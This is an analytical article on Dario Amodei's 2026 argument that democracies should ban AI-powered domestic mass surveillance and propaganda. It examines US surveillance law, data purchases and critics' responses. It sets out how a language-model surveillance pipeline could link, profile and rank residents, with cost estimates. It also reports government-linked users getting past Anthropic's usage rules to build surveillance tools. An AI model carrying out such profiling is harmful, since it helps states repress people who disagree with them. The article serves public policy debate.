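# Dario Amodei's call for democracies to forgo AI-powered domestic mass surveillance and propaganda

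## What did Amodei ask democracies to give up?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that democracies should arm themselves with AI against authoritarian rivals but completely rule out using it for mass surveillance of their own people or for mass propaganda. Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon's name since 2025) clashed over the surveillance limit later that year.

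Amodei recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. He worked at Google Brain, an AI research group, and then at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, which hosted him as a speaker, he was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose alongside profit.

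The argument comes from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he posted on his personal blog on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, noted that most headlines focused on the forecast that AI would displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the essay a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. The new essay covers the dangers on the way to those benefits.

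### Powerful AI and the people who might own it

Most of the essay is about AI systems more capable than those available when it was published. Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do at a computer. It can work alone for days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate jobs or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." He thought it could be one or two years away, but that it could also take considerably longer.

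He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about if such a country appeared around 2027. The AI might turn hostile, terrorists might use it, or it might disrupt the economy or change life so fast that it causes other problems. The argument about surveillance and propaganda concerns another danger, which he calls "misuse for seizing power", in which the AI obeys a government or company that wants to dominate everyone else. Here he fears large actors more than small ones. A lone attacker can cause great destruction if defense is hard enough, but seizing power requires overcoming everyone, and only actors who are already strong, or close to the AI, have much chance of doing that.

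### Four tools

Amodei describes four uses of powerful AI that could create or entrench an autocracy. He grants that some of them can serve legitimate defensive purposes, but objects that their structure tends to favor autocracies.

He begins with fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human taking part in the decision. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, controlled locally by powerful AI and coordinated by a stronger system. Such a force might defeat any army in the world, and it could also follow every citizen around. Drone warfare in Ukraine is a very small step in this direction, though he notes that most of the weapons there are not yet fully autonomous.

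In Amodei's account of AI surveillance, a sufficiently powerful system could probably compromise any computer in the world, and its owner could then read and make sense of all electronic communication. He fears that a government could use this to compile a complete list of the people who disagree with it, including those who never showed it in anything they said or did. The government could spot disloyalty while it was still forming and stamp it out.

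The AI propaganda Amodei describes is more intimate than broadcasts or fake accounts. People already form romantic attachments to chatbots, and some lose touch with reality in long conversations with them. Amodei extrapolates from this to an AI agent that learns about a person over years and uses that knowledge to shape all of their opinions. He conjectures that such future agents could essentially brainwash "many (most?)" people into any ideology.

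The remaining tool is a "virtual Bismarck" (after the Prussian statesman), an AI that advises a government on strategic decisions in diplomacy, war and economic policy. It could also work out how best to use the other three tools to take power.

### Why democracies come second

After describing the tools, Amodei ranks the actors who might misuse them. He considers their access to AI, their existing political power, and any record of repression.

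Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Democracies that are competitive in AI come next, followed by non-democratic countries that host large datacenters. These countries could seize the datacenters and run advanced models on them, but they mostly lack companies able to build such models. AI companies come last, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. They have the expertise and the datacenters, and some talk daily with tens or hundreds of millions of users whom they could try to brainwash, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

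Amodei ranks democracies second among the actors he fears could use AI to seize power, which is high for governments he wants to arm. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had called propaganda and surveillance major tools "in the autocrat's toolkit" and had looked to a coalition of democracies to gain the lead in AI and set the terms. He still wants democracies to lead, but in 2026 he adds that they could be dangerous too, because AI tools need so few people to operate them.

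A repressive government needs people to listen to the recordings, draw up the lists, make the arrests and, at worst, fire on the crowd, and any of them can refuse. Amodei makes this point first about autocracies, which are limited in how repressive they can be because the people they rely on "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be." Democracies add legal safeguards that keep soldiers and spies from turning on the population. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military to enforce domestic law. But AI tools "require so few people to operate" that a government might get around both the safeguards and the norms that support them.

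This claim is more about enforcement than about the content of the law. A statute can protect people less even if its wording stays the same, because fewer officials are in a position to stop an unlawful order from being carried out. Amodei restated the worry five months later in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), writing that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders, whereas professionally trained humans would be more likely to object.

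The argument fits drones best and surveillance nearly as well, since an AI that reads a billion conversations replaces a huge number of analysts. It fits propaganda less well, because a state broadcaster can already reach millions with a modest staff and so doesn't need many people to cooperate. But AI would let a government assign every citizen a personal persuader, which would take too many people if the persuaders had to be human.

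Amodei also writes that some of the safeguards are "already gradually eroding in some democracies," but he names no country. On the day he published the essay, he linked it to events in Minneapolis, where Alex Pretti had died in a shooting during a federal immigration crackdown. Bloomberg Law's *Amodei, Hoffman Join Tech Workers Decrying Minnesota Violence* (2026) quotes his post on X, in which he wrote that "given the horror we're seeing in Minnesota," the emphasis on democratic rights at home was "particularly relevant." The post is not evidence that anyone had used AI in the way he fears.

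Amodei compares AI in the hands of democracies to an immune system. Democracies need it to fight off autocracies, but it could also harm them, just as an immune system can attack the body it protects.

### Five defenses

Before he turns to remedies, Amodei answers two reasons for calm. One is the nuclear deterrent. He doubts that it would hold against powerful AI, and he points out that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda alone might never produce a clear moment at which a nuclear response made sense. The other is that people will develop countermeasures. He replies that these would take comparably powerful AI, and that even a stable balance between rival states would leave each state free to repress its own population, which has no powerful AI with which to defend itself. So a balance of power abroad doesn't protect anyone at home, and he needs a separate remedy for that. He proposes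 five defenses in all:

1. Sell no chips, chip-making tools or datacenters to the Chinese Communist Party.
2. Use AI to strengthen democracies against autocracies, including through their military and intelligence services.
3. Draw a hard line against AI abuses within democracies.
4. Build on that line to create an international taboo against the worst abuses.
5. Keep a close watch on AI companies and on their connection to government.

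The third is the one in which Amodei asks democracies to give something up. He says they may use AI to defend themselves in any way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." Democracies already resemble autocracies to some degree, since both keep armies and spies, and this rule alone doesn't specify how much more resemblance is too much. Amodei makes it more specific by sorting the four tools.

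Amodei considers two uses of AI, domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, "bright red lines and entirely illegitimate." He would back these limits with civil liberties legislation or perhaps a constitutional amendment, because he doubts that existing law, including the Fourth Amendment, covers everything AI makes possible. For fully autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI, he instead calls for "extreme care and scrutiny" together with guardrails. His main fear about these uses is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests more direct oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

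Amodei distinguishes the tools by whether democracies have a legitimate use for them. Autonomous weapons might save Taiwan from invasion, and good strategic advice might help a democracy survive, but he sees no legitimate use for mass surveillance or propaganda aimed at a government's own population. He treats this as evident and doesn't argue for it, so he doesn't answer those who think that bulk monitoring at home catches terrorists or foreign agents.

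Amodei wants to forbid absolutely the use of the strongest AI tools against a democracy's own people, but he does not sort the tools by how dangerous they are. He permits a drone army, though by his own account it is a fearsome instrument for a coup, and it is the clearest case of his "few people" argument. His June essay accepts a case for using fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries but would ban their domestic use, including by law enforcement, because "there is no justification for their use against Americans." He can ask for this restraint during an arms race because, while China's rivals may need drone swarms to counter Chinese ones, the United States gains no obvious protection from Chinese domestic surveillance by spying on Americans.

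### What he did not ask for

Amodei does not ask democracies to give up military AI or foreign intelligence work. He supports arming them with the tools they need "to defeat autocracies", and says Anthropic considers it important to supply the intelligence and defense communities of the US and its democratic allies. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside."

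He doesn't oppose all surveillance at home, either. Domestic mass surveillance means collecting and analyzing information about a country's population at large, which is different from tapping one suspect's phone under a warrant. Amodei doesn't say at what point many targeted searches become mass surveillance. His examples, such as a list of every dissenter in the country, are so clearly mass surveillance that they don't help to locate that point.

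The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* introduced two further confusions. Its account of the essay included a proposal that democracies use superior AI to "win the information war," but that phrase comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei added that democracies probably don't need to deliver propaganda, only to counter attacks and unblock the flow of information. The article also said that he "acknowledges" that the Fourth Amendment already makes mass surveillance illegal. In the essay, he attributes that view to people who think nothing more needs doing, and he answers them.

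### From a domestic line to an international taboo

The fourth defense depends on the third. Once democracies have drawn the line for themselves, Amodei wants them to use it as a precedent for a worldwide norm against AI-enabled totalitarianism. He concedes that international cooperation has lost political support but says it is sorely needed here. He would "in some cases" treat large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI, and certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons, as crimes against humanity. That category of international law covers widespread or systematic attacks on civilians, and courts can try individual leaders for such crimes.

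That list no longer includes the word "domestic." A democracy that used powerful AI to read the messages of an entire foreign population would comply with the third defense but might violate the taboo proposed in the fourth. Amodei doesn't say which cases the taboo covers, so it could conflict with his support for foreign intelligence work.

He also describes a stronger position, that autocracy itself becomes unacceptable once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution. He presents this as a possible view, and his argument for the taboo doesn't depend on it.

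In June, Amodei went beyond condemnation and proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips, the economic benefits of AI and mutual defense, and deny chips to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. One safeguard would close the data broker loophole, which lets the US government buy personal data without a warrant, even when it might need one to demand the same data. A government that insisted on using AI to repress its people would therefore lose access to the technology. The June essay contains no comparable measure against propaganda, and Amodei has so far named no law that would enforce that red line.

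## Is the danger real, and does the law already prevent it?

Amodei's red lines are needed only if AI can do what he fears and the law doesn't already stop governments from trying it. He is mostly right about surveillance. Researchers have demonstrated important parts of the process, and American law leaves a large gap, though it restricts the government more than his main example suggests. There is much less evidence for his claim about propaganda.

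### From scattered data to a ranked list

Governments could gather data on whole populations well before they could make much use of it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting communications records in bulk. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that the NSA had far more data than it could analyze and struggled to show Congress any successes. The only example it could offer involved a single $8,500 donation to the Somali terror group al-Shabab.

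Language models make it much easier to analyze surveillance data. Suppose a government wants to know who in a city is likely to protest against immigration raids. It could collect data such as social media posts, location records from phone apps, browsing histories and perhaps recordings from street microphones, which software would transcribe. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), analysts using earlier tools had to sort information into categories such as name and phone number before they could begin. A language model can process the raw transcripts and posts.

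The system then has to link each piece of text to a person. Older tools mostly did this by finding the same identifier, such as a phone number, in two datasets. A language model can also use what people write about and how they write. Just Security cites studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a set of interviews from which the publisher had redacted identifying details.

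Once the text is linked to names, the model can infer people's opinions. Other studies found that language models can accurately infer people's politics from writing that doesn't state them. This is a modest version of the list of hidden dissenters that Amodei fears. Finally, an analyst can ask the model to rank residents by how likely they are to join the protest.

The ranking would contain many mistakes. If 10,000 people in a city of a million plan to protest, and the system classifies 90% of people correctly, it will flag 9,000 protesters and 99,000 others. About eleven of every twelve people flagged would not be planning to protest. Such a system would be even worse at finding terrorists, who are rarer. These errors matter less to a government that wants to frighten its opponents, because it loses little by frightening bystanders too. Just Security also warns that analysts may assume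 the output is correct, since they could fear blame for ignoring a true flag more than for acting on a false one.

A million people who each speak 10,000 words a day produce 10 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so an AI system that read everything would do the work of about 83,000 people. At $200 a day each, their wages would come to almost $17 million a day.

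AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and 10 billion English words make roughly 13 billion tokens. When Anthropic launched its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it charged $1 per million tokens of input. At that price, reading the 10 billion words would cost about $13,000. Even at ten times the price, the total would be less than 1% of the wages. Reading the speech of all 340 million Americans at Haiku's price would cost around $4.5 million a day, or $1.6 billion a year, which a large government could afford.

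This estimate leaves out the microphones and the transcription of about a million hours of speech a day, which would probably cost more than the reading. It also assumes a single pass through the text with almost no written output, but linking and ranking would take more. Even if the cost were fifty times higher, it would be a small fraction of the wage bill, and the government wouldn't need 83,000 people willing to do the work. According to Just Security, the US Army used some 1,500 agents during the Vietnam War to spy on civil rights, antiwar and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

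Ball argues that existing models could already run a surveillance system like this in real time, and that only policy and budgets prevent it. But he presents the complete system as a near-future hypothetical, and the studies of separate steps don't show how well it would work on a whole city's messy data. The danger doesn't depend on Amodei's more extreme premise that AI could break into any computer in the world, because so much of the data is already for sale.

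### Could the government record every street corner?

Amodei argues that the Fourth Amendment isn't enough. He imagines the US government recording all public conversations, including those on street corners. He writes that this "would likely not be unconstitutional," and that AI could use the recordings to work out the loyalties of most citizens.

The Fourth Amendment usually requires the police to get a warrant for a search. Under a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), the police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable. Katz had made his calls from a public phone booth, and the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI needed a warrant to record them from outside. So a conversation can be private even in a public place. But the Court also said that the amendment doesn't protect what people knowingly expose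 to the public, which is the best support for Amodei's claim. If someone talks loudly beside strangers, for example, a police officer among them can listen without a warrant.

Recording everyone all the time is different from seeing someone in public. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to get seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Any passer-by could have seen the man on the street, but nobody could have followed him and everyone else everywhere for a week. The Court found that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements," but said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

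The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit applied this reasoning to an entire city in 2021. Baltimore's police had hired a company to fly planes that photographed about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day, and the company kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared only as a dot. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, the court ruled 8–7 that the police needed a warrant to use the images, because they could follow a dot home and combine the images with other data to identify the person. This is the closest precedent for Amodei's street microphones, though it binds only courts in one region.

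Five months after Amodei's essay, the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained location records from Google for phones within 150 meters of a Virginia credit union. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data was not a search, and that Okello Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. The Court rejected both arguments, 6 to 3. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the decision casts serious doubt on whether the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for whatever they hand to a company, applies to digital information.

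These rulings concerned location, and a government lawyer could argue that speech is different because people choose to speak where others can hear them but can hardly avoid leaving a location trail. But an archive of every public conversation would reveal where people were as well as what they thought. It would cover everyone, and officials could search it years later. Those features troubled the Court in *Carpenter*. Amodei is probably right about a single recording on a street corner, but "likely not unconstitutional" is too confident for the massive program he describes, whose constitutionality is better described as an open question.

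Two statutes also restrict such surveillance. The Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a crime to record a spoken conversation with a device when the speakers justifiably expect that nobody is doing so, unless a court approves or one of the speakers consents. Two friends talking quietly on an empty street might well be justified in expecting that, and a microphone that records everything would record them too. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include free speech. It has an exception for authorized law enforcement, but a file on the loyalties of most citizens would be very hard to fit within it. These statutes don't contradict Amodei, who wrote only about the Constitution, but they make his example a weaker illustration of a gap in the law.

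Amodei's case is stronger on what the government does with data after collecting it. The Fourth Amendment mainly governs how the government gets information, and officials don't usually need a new warrant to analyze data they already hold lawfully with better software. People may also be unable to challenge surveillance in court. When citizens sued over the Army's Vietnam-era spying, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) because they hadn't shown that the program's existence had caused them any specific harm.

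### Buying what the government may not demand

The data broker loophole is the strongest evidence for Amodei's view of the law. Phone apps and websites collect records of where people go and what they read, and brokers resell them. *Carpenter* requires a warrant when the government compels a phone company to hand over location records, but federal agencies argue that it doesn't apply when they buy similar records. *Chatrie* did not settle this, because the police in that case had demanded the data.

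The purchases can be very large. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with over 98 million downloads, and that several military branches bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The Department of War admits that it buys commercial data but hasn't revealed how much. A senator said in a speech in the Congressional Record that the Department of Homeland Security had reportedly used the loophole to track protesters in real time.

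Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that AI makes this gap more serious because it can automatically combine records that may be "individually innocuous" into a picture of anyone's life, and do so for huge numbers of people. He added that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up.

Internal rules do little to fill the gap. A 2024 framework for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data, but Just Security points out that it doesn't list location data as sensitive and lets each agency decide. The intelligence community published its first report on its purchases in September 2026. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that Congress should require the same openness from federal law enforcement.

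In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed four civil liberties measures:

- Make fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers, perhaps with an "off switch" in the hands of a judge or review panel.
- Ban the use of these weapons at home.
- Close the data broker loophole.
- Give anyone facing adverse government action, such as a regulatory or legal case, access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

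Only the third proposal restricts surveillance directly. It would stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but it wouldn't stop the government from recording street corners or analyzing posts that anyone can read for free. Amodei's own January example would therefore remain possible under the June proposals. The fourth proposal could help someone whom an AI system had wrongly flagged, if that person learned of the government's action.

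Congress had not closed the loophole by early December 2026. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up. Reformers have since tied the issue to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the agencies also collect vast numbers of Americans' communications under Section 702, and that the government doesn't count this collection as mass domestic surveillance. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* reports that a 2024 proposal to require a warrant for searching these communications failed in a 212–212 vote.

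Two Senate bills would restrict government purchases of personal data. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the SAFE Act, from Republican Mike Lee and Democrat Richard Durbin, would close the loophole that allows these purchases. Lee and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced the broader *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which would bar federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers and require warrants for location data, browsing history and chatbot records. In the House, Republican Warren Davidson offered an amendment in April to close what his office described as a way around *Carpenter* (*Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans Data*).

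None of this has passed. In April, the House approved a three-year renewal of Section 702 with limited changes, such as requiring a lawyer's approval before targeted reviews of Americans' information, according to Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). The Senate declined to take up the bill, and Congress instead extended the program for 45 days (The Washington Times, 2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March.

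Supporters of Section 702 hope to renew it through the annual defense bill before the newly elected Congress meets. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act quickly because he says next year would bring "a very different 702" (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mark Warner is reportedly pushing for the same timetable (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of 18 November, Congress hadn't decided whether to include the renewal in the defense bill. If it renews Section 702 without the reforms, supporters of a ban on data purchases will lose much of their leverage.

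### Could AI brainwash people?

Amodei's propaganda claim is about future systems, and he extrapolates it from today's users' romances with chatbots and chatbot-related delusions. These cases show that chatbots can strongly affect some users, but not that anyone can steer a user toward a chosen ideology, let alone most of a population.

In his January essay, Amodei also mentions the worry that TikTok could carry Chinese Communist Party propaganda to children. He expects a personal agent that gets to know someone over years to be "dramatically more powerful." Such an agent could fit its arguments to one person, which is a reason to expect more influence, but the comparison doesn't show how much more.

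The idea of an AI agent "essentially brainwashing" most people remains a conjecture. A direct test would have to follow people for years while an agent learned what moved them and tried to shape many of their opinions at once. Even that wouldn't reproduce life under a government that also controls the news and punishes dissent. Long contact might build trust and make persuasion stronger, or people might learn to discount the agent's advice. But a government could do serious damage with much less persuasion, since a shift of a few percentage points can decide an election.

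### Why propaganda is harder to ban

The US Constitution has no equivalent of the Fourth Amendment for propaganda. The First Amendment restricts government censorship but generally leaves the government free to promote its own views. Most limits on propaganda come from spending laws. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend funds on "publicity or propaganda" that it hasn't authorized, and a separate statute applies a similar rule to the military. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, interprets the general ban as covering purely partisan material, self-promotion and messages that conceal their government source. It can find violations but can't prosecute anyone. The Smith–Mundt Act of 1948 restricted the domestic use of broadcasts and other material that the State Department made for foreign audiences. Congress relaxed the act in 2012 but still barred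 the department from using its funds to influence American public opinion. Another law prohibits US agencies from taking covert action intended to influence domestic politics or opinion.

These rules would probably forbid a secret government chatbot that campaigned for the president. They give much less protection against an official assistant that openly tries to persuade every citizen to support government policy, especially if Congress has funded it.

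Lawmakers can ban particular acts of surveillance, such as recording a conversation or buying location data without a warrant. It is much harder to separate legitimate persuasion from illegitimate persuasion. Governments legitimately urge people to get vaccinated, join the army and pay their taxes, and a health department might use AI to tailor its advice to each patient. A workable law could target secrecy, deliberate falsehood, or the use of private data to exploit a person's weaknesses, but each would cover only part of what Amodei fears. He hasn't chosen among them, and none of the four civil liberties measures in his June essay addresses propaganda.

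## What have critics and supporters said about the argument?

Early reviewers of *The Adolescence of Technology* mostly wrote about parts of the essay other than its proposed limits on democracies' use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. Kahn, in Fortune, called the essay a must-read for its remedies but discussed only economic ones, such as philanthropy by the rich and taxes on AI profits. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, applauded Amodei for writing down his principles, especially his preference for evidence and narrow rules. Neither reviewer mentioned the limits on surveillance and propaganda, but The Decoder treated the limits on democracies as Amodei's central demand.

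Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, liked much of the essay, and it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic, but he thought Amodei caricatured people who are more worried about AI and asked for too little. Shakeel Hashim made a similar complaint in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly mild transparency law for AI companies, while Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive in one or two. Hashim was writing about AI that escapes human control, but the timing is even worse for the red lines against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, which Amodei suggests might need a constitutional amendment. An amendment normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which last ratified one in 1992.

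Mowshowitz agreed that somebody has to draw the red lines, and added that a line only works if keeping it is painful. He doubted that surveillance should rank high among the dangers, since an AI that could break into any computer could do much worse. That is a fair point about the AI Amodei imagines, but surveillance needs much weaker systems, so it could become a danger well before the others. None of these reviewers examined the propaganda limit in detail.

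### Support for the surveillance limit

The surveillance limit got much more attention in March, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became news. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology told a federal appeals court that existing law doesn't adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance, and called Anthropic's advocacy for strict limits crucial. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* noted that Congress banned domestic bulk collection under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2015, but that agencies now undermine the ban by buying data.

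Some conservatives agreed. The Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* argued that records of how people live need firmer protection than the right to privacy judges have inferred from the Bill of Rights.

*Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, adds an argument that Amodei did not make. The institute argues that governments usually introduce mass surveillance for a purpose many people accept. It notes that counterterrorism programs have grown into broader monitoring, and that some governments later used pandemic contact tracing for domestic surveillance. If programs tend to expand in this way, an absolute ban is safer than judging each one by its stated purpose.

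These groups support a legal limit without necessarily accepting Amodei's forecasts about AI, and not all of them want a company to set that limit. The digital rights group EFF welcomed Anthropic's stand but wanted Congress and the courts to impose the restrictions. It quoted Amodei telling an interviewer that this was Congress's job.

### Does the warning serve Anthropic's interests?

Some critics accuse Amodei of stoking fear to obtain regulations that small competitors can't afford. Frazier makes a milder version of this argument, saying that Amodei has "significant skin in the game" and warning that high compliance costs favor established companies and could increase the concentration of power that Amodei fears. Amodei can reply that the California and New York transparency laws he supports exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. But Frazier says startups dispute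 whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

This dispute is about safety rules for AI developers. A ban on government mass surveillance wouldn't burden a startup unless it wanted to sell surveillance, and Anthropic would lose the same business. The company's own limits have already been expensive. According to EFF, the military ended a $200 million contract with Anthropic, and OpenAI then made its own deal. The charge of self-interest fits Amodei's call for chip export controls better, because they would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

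The argument might still improve Anthropic's reputation. Kahn thought the essay was partly a "novella-length marketing message," though not an insincere one, and observed that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win corporate customers. Months before the essay, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* argued that a company that refuses to take part in domestic surveillance is protecting itself as much as taking an ethical stand.

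Anyone can check the court rulings and records of data purchases behind the surveillance argument, so Amodei's motives matter much less there than for claims where readers have to rely on his judgment, such as his forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

### Selling AI to the governments he wants to restrain

Anthropic worked with the Pentagon from 2024 as a subcontractor of Palantir, a data analytics company, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). Palantir also works for immigration enforcement. According to government disclosures reported by Transformer, Immigration and Customs Enforcement used Palantir's software to process tips and extract addresses from documents, and Customs and Border Protection used tools from several AI companies, including Anthropic, to summarize documents.

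None of this contradicts Amodei's principle, since he openly wants to arm democracies and objects only to particular uses. A harder question is whether Anthropic can detect those uses. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* quotes Amodei's explanation of why technical safeguards can't. A model lacks information about where its data came from, so it can't determine whether it is analyzing Americans or foreigners, or whether people consented. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, adds that Anthropic almost certainly can't monitor how the military uses Claude on some classified systems. Anthropic would then be relying on the government to follow its restrictions in good faith.

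In September, Anthropic reported that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran had used Claude to streamline surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). In Mali, a single consultant for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system for collecting mobile phone data. The case strongly supports Amodei's claim that AI lets very few people carry out repression. It also shows that Anthropic's usage rules didn't stop the consultant from using Claude to build the system.

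Hashim also finds it inconsistent that Amodei warns about non-democratic countries with large datacenters yet lets such countries invest in Anthropic. Amodei says in a footnote that datacenters in these countries might help democracies compete with China, especially if companies from democracies control them, but this doesn't address taking the countries' money. Hashim's objection stands because investors share in the profits, even if they don't necessarily gain control of the models.

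### Why only domestic surveillance?

Amodei's red line protects a country's own population. Irion (2026), a data law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, objects in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that this leaves the rest of the world exposed. Irion argues that no enforceable treaty would stop US agencies from using AI to analyze the foreign communications they already collect. Privacy International says a consumer company would look ridiculous if its privacy policy protected only Americans. It also cites the UN human rights chief's view that indiscriminate mass surveillance violates human rights law because nobody can assess whether it is necessary and proportionate in each person's case.

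A defender could reply that governments have much more power over their own people than over foreigners. A government can arrest people at home or take away their benefits, and if it knows who all its domestic opponents are, it might never lose another election. Amodei's argument is about preventing a seizure of power, so it makes sense to begin with domestic uses. But foreigners can't vote the American government out, and the US military can kill people abroad in ways it can't at home.

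Amodei's support for using intelligence services against autocracies doesn't fully answer Irion either. It might justify spying on Chinese officials, or perhaps on large numbers of Chinese citizens, but it doesn't justify reading every German's messages. Germany and the United States could even spy on each other's populations and exchange the results without either surveilling its own people. A rule based on human rights would prohibit such surveillance, but it would also prohibit some of the foreign intelligence work that Amodei wants to strengthen.

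Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports Anthropic's position but notes that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. For example, cameras outside the Pentagon that compare every visitor's face with pictures of known terrorists are a form of mass surveillance, and they are legal. But a limit that covered only illegal surveillance would add nothing to the Pentagon's promise to obey the law.

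Wittes suggests that Anthropic define the prohibited use as secretly gathering bulk data on large numbers of Americans for intelligence purposes, without a warrant or other legal process. His definition would allow disease tracking, but it would also let Claude analyze data that the government already holds lawfully. Amodei worries most about this analysis, because AI makes it easy. A ban on building political profiles of people who are not suspected of a crime would better address his concern and still allow disease tracking.

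### Arming governments that might turn on their people

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that rivalry between great powers is reckless if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes. It would judge states by whether they are aggressive, because an autocracy that represses its own people won't necessarily attack other countries. It also says Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe.

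Amodei worries about what a rival could do as well as what it intends. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so a small lead might become permanent. Every other country would then depend on the leader's restraint. This is a serious reason not to let China win, but Chinese officials could say the same about the United States. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Amodei's plan to deny China chips and use the extra time to build AI more carefully would not resolve the dilemma, because China would still have strong reason to catch up.

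Arming democracies is also risky if they don't stay democratic. An elected government could pack the courts, take over the main broadcasters and keep holding elections that the opposition can barely contest. Amodei's January essay contains no test for when Anthropic should stop supplying such a government. His June proposal for a coalition of democracies is better on this point, because it sets conditions on how members use AI at home. But someone would have to enforce those conditions against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips that the coalition would share.

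Mowshowitz's deeper worry is that if AI replaces people, a government could ignore the public without spying on anyone. Democracy has worked partly, he argues, because governments need their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Amodei accepts much of this when he discusses the economy, warning that the social contract might fail once the population loses its economic leverage. The red lines would therefore be insufficient even if every democracy respected them, though they could still keep opposition possible while people worked out what else to do.

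### Who watches the AI companies?

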